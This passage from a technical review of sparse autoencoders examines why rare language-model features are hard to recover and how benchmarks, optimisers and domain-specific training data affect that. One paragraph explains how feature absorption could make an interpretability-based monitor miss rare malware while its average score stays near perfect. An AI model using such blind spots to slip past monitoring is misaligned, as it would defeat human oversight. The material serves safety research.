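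Uneven frequencies slightly improved recovery for the other three designs, as they did for TopK in Choi and colleagues' largest settings. In both cases, the SAEs found almost no features when all were equally common, but found some of the most common features when frequencies were uneven.

Explained variance was about 0.71 for all four designs on the uneven data, so it did not show that TopK had found five times as many features. If the 43% of features that TopK found were the most common ones, they accounted for over 98% of all feature firings, and a good encoder should have used them to explain far more than 71% of the variance. Much of the remaining error could come from an amortisation gap, although some would come from directions that were only approximately right.

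In Choi and colleagues' sixteen settings, BatchTopK, which fixes the number of active latents only on average, was never more than 0.11 behind TopK. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better on their data because it fixes the number on every sample, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. That may be true of their data, but it isn't a general rule.

The papers' results also differ on how many features TopK can handle. It found practically all of 3,200 equally common features in 100 dimensions, or 32 per dimension, yet did no better than chance with 16 per dimension in Choi and colleagues' largest setting. Crowding alone therefore can't explain that failure. The dictionary in Choi and colleagues' setting has about 9.4 million numbers to learn, compared with 320,000 in the smaller problem, so TopK might have needed longer training.

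### Random baselines on real models

Korznikov and colleagues also asked whether the usual scores for SAEs on language models would reveal failures like these. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and compared them with versions in which some of the weights stayed random:

- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
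- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- With a frozen encoder, the weights that decide which inputs activate each latent stay random, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

The next table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs in the middle of Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how well a single latent can identify concepts such as a person's profession or the language of a text. Guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

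| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Latents from the soft-frozen version were also nearly as easy to interpret, scoring 0.88 in an automated test against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues say the baselines match fully trained SAEs, which is a little too strong. Across all their models and layers, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance and in 41 of 60 comparisons of probing and editing. But many of the differences are small, given that the baselines' weights are partly random.

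The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that start. The encoder is also trained, so a latent could detect a feature well even if its decoder direction is wrong. The frozen encoder is a more convincing baseline because its latents respond to random directions. It still achieved over 60% of the fully trained SAE's advantage over guessing in the probing test. Among 73,728 random latents, a few will correlate with almost any common concept by chance.

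TopK's advantage on synthetic data did not show up in these tests, since its partly random versions also came close to the fully trained one on Gemma. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the advantage is an artefact of their simplified data, but their results don't establish this. If these scores can barely distinguish a trained SAE from a partly random one, they would probably also fail to show that TopK had recovered more of the model's features.

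## SynthSAEBench: learning and detecting the rarest of 16,384 known features

Choi and colleagues averaged their scores over every feature, which hides the results for the rarest ones. SynthSAEBench, a benchmark that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released in February 2026, is large enough to score rare features separately. Ten SAE training methods now have published F1 scores for the benchmark's rarest quarter of features. Unlike the sixteen synthetic settings, SynthSAEBench also includes some features that occur only together with others.

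### How the benchmark makes a sample

The benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. On average, a feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. A program builds each sample as follows:

1. It draws a random number for each feature from a bell curve. The numbers are weakly correlated because they share 25 random factors.
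2. A feature fires if its number is above a threshold, which depends on the feature's frequency. The threshold is 0.25 standard deviations for a feature that should fire on 40% of samples, and 3.3 for one that should fire on 0.05%.
3. Many features have a parent, and the program switches them off if the parent is off. If several children of the same parent fire, it keeps one at random.
4. Each active feature gets a strength, which averages 5 for the most common features and 4 for the rarest. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's.
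5. The program multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds the results together, along with a constant vector.

The parents and children form 128 trees, which contain 10,880 of the features. The other 5,504 are not in any tree. A child is always rarer than its parent, just as golden retrievers are rarer in text than dogs.

The frequencies follow a power law with a tail exponent s of 0.5, from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest. With that exponent alone, the rarest feature would have a frequency of about 0.3%, so the benchmark rescales the curve to reach 0.05%. If the rescaling is linear, the listed frequencies add up to an average of about 59 active features per sample, but the actual average is 34. The one-child rule probably accounts for most of the difference. If so, many features deep in the trees are rarer than their listed frequencies.

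SAEs normally train on 200 million of these samples, so a feature with a frequency of 0.05% occurs about 100,000 times. In Choi and colleagues' hardest setting, the rarest feature occurred about 500 times. A shortage of examples therefore can't explain why an SAE misses a feature here.

The rarest features are also slightly weaker, so missing the most common feature adds about 1,250 times as much to the SAE's loss as missing the rarest.

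### The standard test has 4,096 latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models presumably also have too few latents. Of the designs they tried, the Matryoshka SAE did best, with an F1 of about 0.88. The linear probes they trained for comparison, simple classifiers that each learn one feature from labelled examples, averaged an F1 of 0.974.

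This gap shows that the activations contain enough information for a simple method to detect the features better than the SAEs do. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained probes only for the 4,096 most common features, so the 0.974 score doesn't measure how well probes detect the rarest ones. Part of the gap may come from how each method decides that a feature is present. They chose the best of 499 cutoffs for each probe, but counted a latent as firing whenever its value was above zero. A latent with many weak false firings might have scored better with its own cutoff.

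The SAE score also mostly excludes the rare features, because it averages over latents instead of features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which used 35 SAEs of this width, assumes that they learn roughly the 4,096 most common features and miss the other 12,288. An SAE can therefore do well on the standard test without learning any of the rarest three quarters of the features.

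The frequency rule from Claude fails on this benchmark. With 4,096 alive latents, the rule would put the threshold at about 0.02%, which is below every feature's listed frequency, so it predicts that the SAE has a latent for every feature. That is impossible because there are four features for every latent. If the rule depends on Zipf's law, as Templeton and colleagues speculated, it fails here because the benchmark's frequencies fall more slowly than that law predicts.

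In the forum post *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Claude, working largely on its own, raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. Its changes included starting with more active latents and gradually reducing their number, and replacing the encoder with one based on older iterative methods. In the comments, the author suspects that much of the gain comes from over-optimising for this particular synthetic model, and plans to test the new SAE on variants with different frequencies and correlations. Until someone runs those tests, it is hard to say how much of the improvement would hold beyond this model.

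Even the ranking of the designs depends on who trains them. Korznikov and colleagues ran four designs on the benchmark with the settings from their own synthetic experiments. TopK matched the true features best, with an average similarity of 0.64 with 20 active latents and 0.83 with 100. Matryoshka came last, with 0.31 and 0.38. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's Matryoshka SAEs did much better, possibly because they were trained with a new loss term to revive dead latents.

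### Absorption: when a specific latent replaces a general one

Suppose the feature "dog" is active on 10% of samples and the feature "golden retriever" on 0.1%, always together with "dog". Their directions are at right angles, and both features have a strength of 1. An ideal SAE has a latent for each feature, so both latents fire when the text is about a golden retriever.

If the second latent points along the sum of the two directions, it can reconstruct a golden retriever perfectly on its own, and the dog latent can stay inactive. The SAE then uses one active latent instead of two, so any pressure towards sparsity favours this solution, which is the feature absorption described earlier.

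The retriever latent still fires at the right times, so its F1 is 1.0, but its direction has a similarity of only 0.71 with the true feature. Anyone who used it to steer the model toward golden retrievers would also add the "dog" direction. The dog latent has the right direction but never fires on golden retrievers. Its F1 is still about 0.995 because golden retrievers are only 1% of dogs.

That high score could hide a dangerous failure. If the general feature were malicious code and the specific one were a rare kind of malware, a monitor that used only the general latent would miss that malware every time. Its average score would still be almost perfect because the malware is rare.

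A wider SAE can make this worse. If it has a latent for every dog breed, its general dog latent might hardly fire. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured absorption in Gemma Scope SAEs, using latents for the first letter of a word. Absorption was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents. Widening an SAE to capture rare concepts can therefore make its latents for general concepts less reliable.

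### Hedging: when a narrow SAE mixes two features

Absorption involves two latents. A different problem appears when an SAE is too narrow to give each feature its own latent. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) attributes this problem to the reconstruction loss. If features are correlated, the SAE can lower its error by putting some of a missing feature into another feature's latent.

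For example, say that feature A fires on 10% of samples and feature B on 1%, and that 80% of B's occurrences coincide with A. The SAE has only one latent for the two, and it fires whenever A does. B is present on 8% of the samples with A and about 0.2% of those without it. The decoder direction with the lowest squared error is then

A + (0.08 − 0.002) B ≈ A + 0.08 B

If A and B were independent, B would be equally common with and without A, so the two terms in the bracket would cancel and the latent would point exactly along A.

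The latent would be a poor detector of B because, although it fires on 80% of B's occurrences, B is present for only 8% of its firings. Its direction would also be little help in identifying B, since the similarity between the two is only 0.08. If B were a hundred times rarer, with the same share of its occurrences coinciding with A, it would contribute only about 0.0008 to that direction. Hedging could add up if hundreds of rare features were correlated with A, but each one would have almost no effect on the latent.

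Chanin and colleagues found hedging in language-model SAEs as well as in toy models, and it was worse in narrower SAEs. They suspect it is one of the main reasons SAEs do worse than supervised methods. In SynthSAEBench, features without a latent outnumber those with one by three to one, so hedging has many opportunities to occur.

A child feature is the extreme case of correlation, because it never occurs without its parent. The correlations from step 1 are weaker. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened them, explained variance rose for most designs and F1 fell slightly, as hedging would predict. The effect was smaller than that of squeezing the features into fewer dimensions, and the changes in MCC were mixed.

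### Why rare features take longer to learn

A wide enough SAE doesn't need to hedge, but it may still learn its rare features too slowly. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues calculated how much slower this learning is in a simplified case (*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, 2026). Their co-author David Chanin also helped create SynthSAEBench.

Suppose a latent fires exactly when its feature is active, but its decoder direction differs slightly from the correct one, by e. The gradient of the reconstruction error is proportional to e on samples where the feature is active, and zero on all others because the latent is off. The average gradient is therefore proportional to p × e, where p is the feature's frequency.

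Gradient descent moves the direction in proportion to this gradient, so with a learning rate η the error shrinks as

e(t) = e(0) × exp(−η p t)

The time it takes to halve the error is proportional to 1/p. A feature that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long.

Raising the learning rate doesn't solve this, because the same rate applies to the common features. If it is too high for them, their directions overshoot and training becomes unstable.

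With many features, latents that often fire together also affect one another's gradients. Vafaii and colleagues handle this with a matrix E. Its diagonal holds each latent's firing frequency, and its other entries record how often each pair of latents fires together. If Φ is the current dictionary and Φ* the best one for the present batch of samples, then plain gradient descent follows

dΦ/dt = −η (Φ − Φ*) E

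They prove that the slowest direction takes at least p_max/p_min times as long as the fastest to reduce its error by the same fraction. In SynthSAEBench, this is

0.4 / 0.0005 = 800

This is a minimum. Latents that often fire together can make the true ratio larger, since there are fewer samples that distinguish them.

Most SAEs are trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. This size is smaller for rare features, which partly offsets their slower learning. But it falls only in proportion to √p, because Adam averages squared gradients, so a few large ones count heavily. Dividing p by √p leaves a learning speed proportional to √p, so the minimum ratio for Adam is the square root of 800, or about 28.

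For a feature that fires on one token in a billion, compared with one that fires on 40% of tokens, the minimum ratios would be 400 million for gradient descent and 20,000 for Adam.

The ratio of 28 applies to latents that already fire at the right moments. For these latents, a benchmark run might be long enough to learn even the rarest features if the most common ones settle within a few thousand steps, since a run of 200 million samples has about 195,000 steps. An untrained SAE first has to get a latent to respond to the rare feature, and if the latent never fires, its direction gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. For Adam, Vafaii and colleagues also hold the scaling of the steps fixed at the value it would have when training is complete. Their result explains why a nearly correct latent improves slowly, but not how long an SAE takes to discover a rare feature.

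### Dividing out the frequency

The slowdown comes from the factor p, so the obvious remedy is to divide by it. A natural gradient does this because it measures the size of a step by how much the model's predictions change, rather than how far the parameters move. Changing the direction of a rarely active latent hardly affects the predictions on average, so the method takes larger steps in that direction's parameters.

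For the dictionary, this means multiplying the gradient by the inverse of a second matrix, E_p. It has the same form as E but contains the frequencies that the model expects before it has fully taken the sample into account:

dΦ/dt = −η (Φ − Φ*) E E_p⁻¹

If E_p equals E, the two cancel, and every direction approaches its best value at the same rate, whether its feature fires on 40% of samples or 0.05%.

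Vafaii and colleagues prove this under strict conditions. The batch, the latents' values and the model's expectations must stay fixed while the dictionary moves. E_p must also match E completely, in the frequencies of pairs of latents as well as the average frequency of each latent. If the match is imperfect, the error still shrinks, but faster in some directions than in others. The method they built on this idea computes E_p from the second-to-last estimates, so the match is only approximate.

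The correction can't replace missing examples either. It speeds up the approach to the best dictionary for the current batch, but a batch without a feature has no information about that feature's direction. Each batch in the main benchmark runs had 2,048 samples, so a feature with a frequency of 0.05% appeared in about one sample per batch. A feature that occurs once in a million samples would appear in only one batch out of about 490. Vafaii and colleagues haven't tested the method at that frequency, where larger steps might mostly amplify noise.

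Their method, BeFOND, has no encoder, and each of its latents is either on or off. For every sample, it starts with a low probability that each latent is on and updates all the probabilities several times. Evidence for one latent counts against others that overlap with it, which is known as explaining away. In their example, a wet lawn might be due to rain or a sprinkler. When the evidence from the roof is ambiguous, each has a 29% probability. If the roof is clearly wet, the probability of rain rises to 96% and that of the sprinkler falls to 3%, even though the lawn is just as wet.

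An ordinary encoder can't do this exactly for overlapping features, because it computes each latent from a single fixed projection of the activation. This limitation is one source of the amortisation gap. When Vafaii and colleagues compressed the benchmark into 256 dimensions, BeFOND's MCC was 0.69 if latents could suppress one another and 0.28 if they couldn't. BeFOND's results on rare features may therefore be due as much to better inference as to the natural gradient.

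### One latent for every feature

Vafaii and colleagues tested recovery of the rare features by giving each method 16,384 latents, one for each true feature, and about 200 million samples. They computed F1 for all the features and separately for the rarest quarter. Each feature in that quarter occurs in about one in 1,000 samples or fewer, based on the frequencies they list.

The MCC in this table compares directions. The last three SAEs used modified training recipes and a single random seed, while the other rows are averages over three seeds.

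| Method | MCC | F1, all features | F1, rarest quarter | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 8,092 |
| BatchTopK | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1,672 |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 5,159 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 149 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 570 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 2 |
| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.3 |
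| BatchTopK, modified | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 504 |
| JumpReLU, modified | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 367 |
| Matryoshka, modified | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 495 |

BeFOND does best on every measure, and its F1 is almost as high for the rarest quarter of features as for all of them. The three most widely used designs do badly on rare features before modification. About half of the JumpReLU SAE's latents are dead, so it could have recovered at most about half of the features.

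The modified recipes were mainly designed to prevent this. For BatchTopK, the recipe kept each latent's strongest positive activation in every batch during most of training, so latents were much less likely to stop activating. For JumpReLU and Matryoshka, the recipes regularly replaced inactive latents with new ones pointing towards whatever the SAE was failing to reconstruct. The recipes also lowered the learning rate towards the end of training and used a new target L0 for each design.

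These changes raised F1 on the rarest quarter of features from 0.19 to 0.73 for JumpReLU and from 0.41 to 0.85 for Matryoshka. The main problem with the original SAEs was probably that many latents had stopped learning. It was evidently not that learning speed was proportional to √p, because the modified SAEs still used Adam. This is encouraging, because reviving latents is much simpler than replacing the encoder and the optimiser.

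Matching Pursuit and the modified Matryoshka SAE both score slightly higher on the rarest quarter of features than on all features together. At these frequencies, rarity isn't necessarily a disadvantage once nearly all latents are alive. This may be partly because many of the rarest features belong to no tree, which makes them easier to separate from others.

The contribution of the natural gradient itself is harder to judge. The closest comparison in the table is with the mean-field method, which also updates its latents in steps for each sample but learns the dictionary with Adam. It scores 0.73 on the rarest quarter against BeFOND's 0.95, though the two differ in other settings too. In a separate test, BeFOND with natural gradients throughout reached 0.28 after 1,000 updates, more than either of two versions with ordinary gradients for the dictionary reached after 100,000. But Vafaii and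 colleagues tuned the versions separately, and the mean-field result with Adam is so much better than 0.28 that plain gradient descent seems a weak baseline.

Two choices may also have favoured BeFOND. Its latents count as firing when their probability is above 0.5, while the ordinary SAEs' latents count as firing at any positive value, so weak false firings lower only the SAEs' scores. The researchers also switched off the rule that makes a child's strength depend on its parent's. BeFOND's latents can't represent different strengths, so data with less variation in strength probably suit it better. Neither choice could easily explain all of BeFOND's lead, because it is also ahead on MCC, which doesn't depend on the cutoff.

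The designs rank very differently here than in the narrow test. With 4,096 latents on the same kind of data, Matching Pursuit had an MCC of 0.71, behind Matryoshka's 0.76. With 16,384 latents, it beat the unmodified Matryoshka SAE by 0.23. Results from narrow SAEs are therefore a poor guide to which design will find the most rare features when the SAE has enough latents for all of them.

Some of the earlier failures in the sixteen settings may also have come from too little training. In Choi and colleagues' setting with 12,288 features and the same tail exponent, Matching Pursuit scored only 0.32 on directions after training on a million samples, with about 60 features active per sample. Here it scores 0.81 with more features, about half as many active per sample and 200 times as many training samples.

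An F1 of 0.95 on these features would correspond to a much lower F1 on much rarer ones, even with the same recall and rate of false firings. For example, a latent with a precision and recall of 0.95 for a feature that occurs in one sample in 2,000 would have an F1 of only about 0.07 if the feature occurred once in a million samples.

### Gemma 2 2B, from 16,000 to 524,000 latents

To test whether BeFOND also helps on a language model, Vafaii and colleagues trained it on 50 million tokens of activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They compared it with SAEs they trained on the same amount of data and with the public Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on 4 to 8 billion tokens.

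The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses one latent, averaged over 113 text classification tasks. The editing score comes from RAVEL, a causal editing test like the one used on the partly random SAEs. For Gemma Scope, the table gives the best score among the SAEs of each width.

| Width | Probing: BeFOND | Probing: BatchTopK | Probing: Gemma Scope | Editing: BeFOND | Editing: BatchTopK | Editing: Gemma Scope |
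|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.771 | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.786 | 0.729 | 0.749 |
| 65,536 | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.779 | 0.814 | 0.745 | 0.749 |
| 131,072 | 0.785 | 0.773 | 0.781 | 0.816 | 0.751 | 0.749 |
| 524,288 | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.827 | 0.748 | 0.756 |

BeFOND clearly leads in editing at every width. In probing, the differences are small, and the best Gemma Scope SAE is slightly ahead at the two smaller widths. With five latents per task instead of one, BeFOND and BatchTopK score nearly the same even at the largest width (0.817 and 0.814).

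BeFOND keeps improving as it gets wider, while BatchTopK has almost stopped improving by 131,072 latents. This is the most interesting result for rare features, because BeFOND's extra latents may be learning rarer concepts. But the improvement could also come from splitting common concepts more usefully or from making the existing latents more accurate. BeFOND's settings also changed with width, so width alone may not explain the improvement.

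Neither the average over 113 classification tasks nor the editing score separately measures how well a method does on rare concepts. The classification tasks need many labelled examples of each concept, and the researchers used these labels to choose the best latent. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs had also come close to fully trained ones on tests of this kind, so a small lead in probing is weak evidence of better features.

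Very rare features are also unlikely to explain BeFOND's results, because it trained on so little data. At the largest width, BeFOND matched Gemma Scope's probing score after about 6 million tokens. A feature that fires on one token in a million would have appeared about six times by then, and about 50 times by the end of training. With 524,288 latents, 50 million tokens is fewer than 100 tokens per latent, whereas Gao and colleagues used about 2,500 per latent for their largest SAE on GPT-4.

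BeFOND could train on more data, but it takes 12 to 14 times as long as BatchTopK for the same number of tokens. At the largest width, it took 989 seconds to train on a million tokens with eight Nvidia H200 processors. At that speed, training on the 8 billion tokens that Gemma Scope used would take about three months, compared with less than a week for BatchTopK.

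## Training on data in which the rare concept is common

Researchers can add text about a rare concept to an SAE's training data instead of widening the SAE until it recovers the concept. This changes only the mix of activations that the SAE learns from, not the language model.

### What mixing does to a frequency

Suppose a concept has frequency p in web text and q in a special corpus, and a share m of the training tokens comes from the special corpus. The concept's frequency in the mixture is

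p' = (1 − m)p + mq

If the concept occurs once in a billion tokens of web text and once in ten thousand tokens of the special corpus, mixing in 1% of the corpus gives

p' = 0.99 × 10^(−9) + 0.01 × 10^(−4) ≈ 10^(−6)

The concept is now about a thousand times as common. If the threshold rule of Templeton and colleagues carries over, an SAE needs about a million alive latents to learn it, instead of a billion. At 2,500 training tokens per latent, the ratio for the large GPT-4 SAE, it needs 2.5 billion tokens, of which only 25 million have to come from the special corpus. Training takes about a millionth of the compute, because the number of latents and the number of tokens both fall by a factor of a thousand.

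These savings are calculated, and nobody seems to have measured the threshold before and after adding text on a topic to the autoencoder's training data. Adding this text also can't strengthen a feature that the language model represents weakly because it was trained on few examples.

The special corpus also adds features other than the target concept. In the example, any feature active on at least one in ten thousand of the corpus's tokens has a frequency of at least one in a million in the combined data. These features include the corpus's jargon, layout and stock phrases, and they all compete with the target concept for latents. Features that appear only in web text are little affected, since they lose just 1% of their frequency.

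Mixing in training data in which the concept is common can help an SAE find a feature for it. But the concept is still just as rare in deployment, so monitoring for it would still produce many false alarms.

### Bioweapons text for Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Anthropic generated synthetic text about bioweapons and added it to an SAE's training data. It had found few latents specific to bioweapons even in its largest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet, where the most relevant ones responded to resources for making dangerous or illegal things, such as bombs and recreational drugs. In the new SAE, the latent that mattered most for predicting harmful biology prompts responded to passages about modifying pathogens, for example to help a virus evade defences. Another important latent responded to the dispersal of viral particles.

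This is the most direct evidence that the approach works for a dangerous topic in a commercial model. But it comes from informal notes, which don't give the amount of text added or the number of new latents. The comparison also doesn't control for the random seed. As *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* showed, retraining on unchanged data with a new seed would also produce many latents that the first SAE lacked. Chance alone probably wouldn't produce latents so close to the added topic, but measuring how many of them are due to the extra data would require training each SAE with several seeds.

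Synthetic text also tends to be repetitive. A latent could respond to the style of the generated passages and still look like a latent for pathogens, unless someone tests it on text from another source.

### Web text against chat logs

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled comparison in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. They trained two SAEs on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small open chat model from Alibaba, with the same width (32,768), settings and number of tokens (400 million each). One SAE was trained on the Pile, a large general text collection, and the other on logs of people talking to chatbots. The researchers then checked how well each SAE could reconstruct the model's refusal direction, the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests.

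The chat SAE did better with one latent than the Pile SAE did with 32. In the Pile SAE, the latent closest to the refusal direction tended to fire on words such as "bomb" wherever they appeared, while the best latent in the chat SAE fired at the end of a harmful request. Kissane and colleagues suggest that the Pile contains much text about harm but very few harmful instructions, so a latent for such instructions would have been useful too rarely for the SAE to learn one.

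The choice of data mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on chat logs using the base model, the version of Qwen from before its training as an assistant, reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the SAE trained on the Pile using the chat model itself.

Each SAE did worse on the other's training data. The chat SAE explained 81% of the variance on chat logs and 74% on the Pile, while the Pile SAE explained 75% on chat logs and 81% on the Pile. The researchers trained only one SAE on each dataset, so part of the difference on refusal could be due to the random seed. They had hoped people could train an SAE once and reuse it for any task, but concluded that this now seemed much less likely.

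### Fine-tuning, starting again or learning the error

With a small corpus on one subject and an existing general SAE, there are several ways to combine them. A 2024 experiment on Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, compared three, using textbooks on single subjects with 1 million to 10 million tokens each:

- Fine-tuning continues the general SAE's training on the textbooks.
- Direct training discards the general SAE and trains a small new one on the textbooks.
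- Residual training keeps the general SAE fixed and trains a small SAE to predict its error, x − x̂, on the textbooks. Adding the two outputs gives the final reconstruction.

Replacing the model's activations with the general SAE's reconstructions makes the model worse at predicting the textbooks. The first test measured loss recovered, which is the share of this decline that a method reverses. Fine-tuning and direct training scored slightly higher than residual training.

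Residual training did better on the other tests. Its typical latent fired much less often on web text than the latents from the other two methods. One latent, for the associative law in mathematics, didn't fire at all on the web text sample. Residual latents were also less similar to those in the general SAE. Fine-tuning hardly changed the general SAE's latents. They fired about as often as before and on the same kinds of text, so the lower loss seems to have come from many small shifts towards the subject rather than from new concepts.

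Two raters then judged random latents from the direct and residual SAEs without knowing which was which. They scored each latent 0 if it was unrelated to the subject, 1 if it was loosely associated and 2 if it was strongly associated. Residual latents scored higher on average in both college mathematics and biology. The raters also marked 22 of the 200 residual latents as especially good, but only 7 from the direct SAEs.

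It makes sense that residual training finds rarer concepts, because common features are much weaker in the error it trains on. Suppose the general SAE reconstructs a common feature at 90% of its strength. The remaining 10% contributes only 1% as much to the squared loss as the full feature would. A rare feature with no latent stays in the error at full strength, so its disadvantage relative to the common feature shrinks a hundredfold.

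Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, used far more data: a billion tokens for each domain. They added a residual SAE with 1,024 latents to a general SAE on Qwen 2.5 7B and compared it with two alternatives. This table gives explained variance on each domain and on general text:

| Method | Chemistry | Russian | UN debates | General text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
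| General SAE alone | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Residual SAE added | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| New latents added, old ones frozen | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.71–0.72 |
| All latents fine-tuned | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45–0.52 |

Fine-tuning the whole SAE gave the best results on each domain but reduced its explained variance on general text by 28% to 38%. Fine-tuning probably made so little difference in the Gemma experiment because its textbooks were at least a hundred times smaller than these domain datasets.

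Adding new latents next to the frozen old ones did about as well as the residual method, though it used a few more active latents per token. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping the old latents frozen. But the residual method's latents were more novel. For example, one responded to hydrogen chemistry, and its closest match in the general SAE was about personal relationships.

Training a new SAE from scratch can also work well, at least for reconstruction. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on about 50 million tokens of only medical text. These SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on general text. A linear function of the activations also predicted less of the remaining error, which suggests that fewer feature directions were missing. The latents included ones for infectious mononucleosis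 and for the sense of taste.

Nearly all of this corpus consists of exam questions in a single format, so some of the gain may come from learning the format. The widest of these SAEs had a million latents and only about 47 training tokens per latent. Ghosh and colleagues found on general text that 50 million tokens can be enough for good reconstruction but not for reproducible latents, so many of the medical latents might not reappear if the SAE were trained on more data.

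None of these studies directly measured recovery of rare concepts. Russian text has many features of its own, and a higher explained variance on it could come entirely from the most common of them.

### Building a corpus from a few examples

A rare topic may have no ready-made corpus. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, start with a small set of examples, called seed data, and search a general corpus for similar text. They then fine-tune a general SAE on the text they find and call the result a Specialized SAE.

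For physics, the seed was 9,200 tokens of research papers, and the search expanded it to 13.9 million tokens of web text. For toxic language, 4,072 tokens grew to 5.25 million. They tried three kinds of search:

- BM25 looks for text that shares distinctive words with the seed.
- Dense retrieval turns each text into a vector with a separate neural network and looks for vectors close to the seed's.
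- TracIn takes the results of either search and ranks them by how similarly they would change the SAE's weights. Its score is the dot product of the SAE's loss gradient on a candidate text with its gradient on the seed.

All three selection methods led to better reconstructions of physics papers than fine-tuning on unselected web text did. Dense retrieval beat BM25, and ranking by TracIn helped a little more. BM25 did badly on physics text written as instructions and answers. Training repeatedly on the seed data improved reconstruction of similar papers but worsened it for the instruction format. Repeating a small corpus of dangerous text could cause the same problem.

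To study rare concepts, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten tokens that each latent makes the language model most likely to produce, then counted how many of the physics corpus's rare tokens appeared on at least one list. Specialized SAEs covered more of these tokens, many of them physics terms. The Gemma experiment, on the same layer of the same model, had found almost nothing new after fine-tuning. The two results may be compatible, because a latent's direction can shift slightly towards physics, enough to change the tenth token on its list, while the latent still responds to the same text. Coverage of rare tokens is therefore weaker evidence of new concepts than it appears.

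Their best-known result comes from removing gender bias from a classifier. They trained the classifier on Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses, using data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it learned to rely on gender. They then removed the latents most responsible for this and measured accuracy on the worst-scoring of four groups (male and female professors, male and female nurses). The Specialized SAEs had trained on 8 million tokens, which the search found using five biographies.

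| SAE | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General, 32,768 latents | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialized, 32,768 latents | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to 4,096 latents | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialized, cut to 4,096 latents | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The improvement from 76.0% to 88.5% almost disappears once the classifier is retrained, but it remains large for the narrow SAEs, which had lost most of their latents. Specialised data evidently helps most when latents are scarce. But gender is one of the most common concepts in biographies, so the test doesn't show that the method recovers rare concepts.

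### Tilting the loss towards the worst tokens

Fine-tuning on a physics corpus still minimises an average, so the SAE learns the most common physics concepts first. Muhamed and colleagues replaced the average with tilted empirical risk, where L_i is the loss on token i in a batch of N tokens:

L̃(t) = (1/t) log((1/N) Σ e^(t L_i))

As t approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average. As t grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. The gradient of L̃ is a weighted average of the tokens' gradients, and each token's weight is

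w_i = e^(t L_i) / Σ_j e^(t L_j)

Take a batch of 1,000 tokens in which 999 have a loss of 1, and one, with a rare feature the SAE can't represent, has a loss of 5:

| t | Tilted loss | Weight of the rare token |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.05 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.69 | 75% |
| 5 | 3.62 | nearly 100% |

In an SAE with only 64 latents, trained on a model of children's stories, tilting reduced the error on rare tokens and slightly raised the average error. In the physics SAEs, it increased the share of rare tokens that the latents covered, with larger increases at higher t. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote explanations of the latents, and with tilting it was better at using those explanations to predict when a latent would fire. Some of the tilted latents became more specialised and others broader. Muhamed and colleagues describe this as giving up some fine control to catch more concepts.

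They also offer a proof that tilting makes an SAE's output shorter to describe, and so easier to interpret. The proof treats the data as one large and one small cluster, and it depends mostly on the assumption that tilting makes the latents fire much less often on the small cluster and only slightly more often on the large one.

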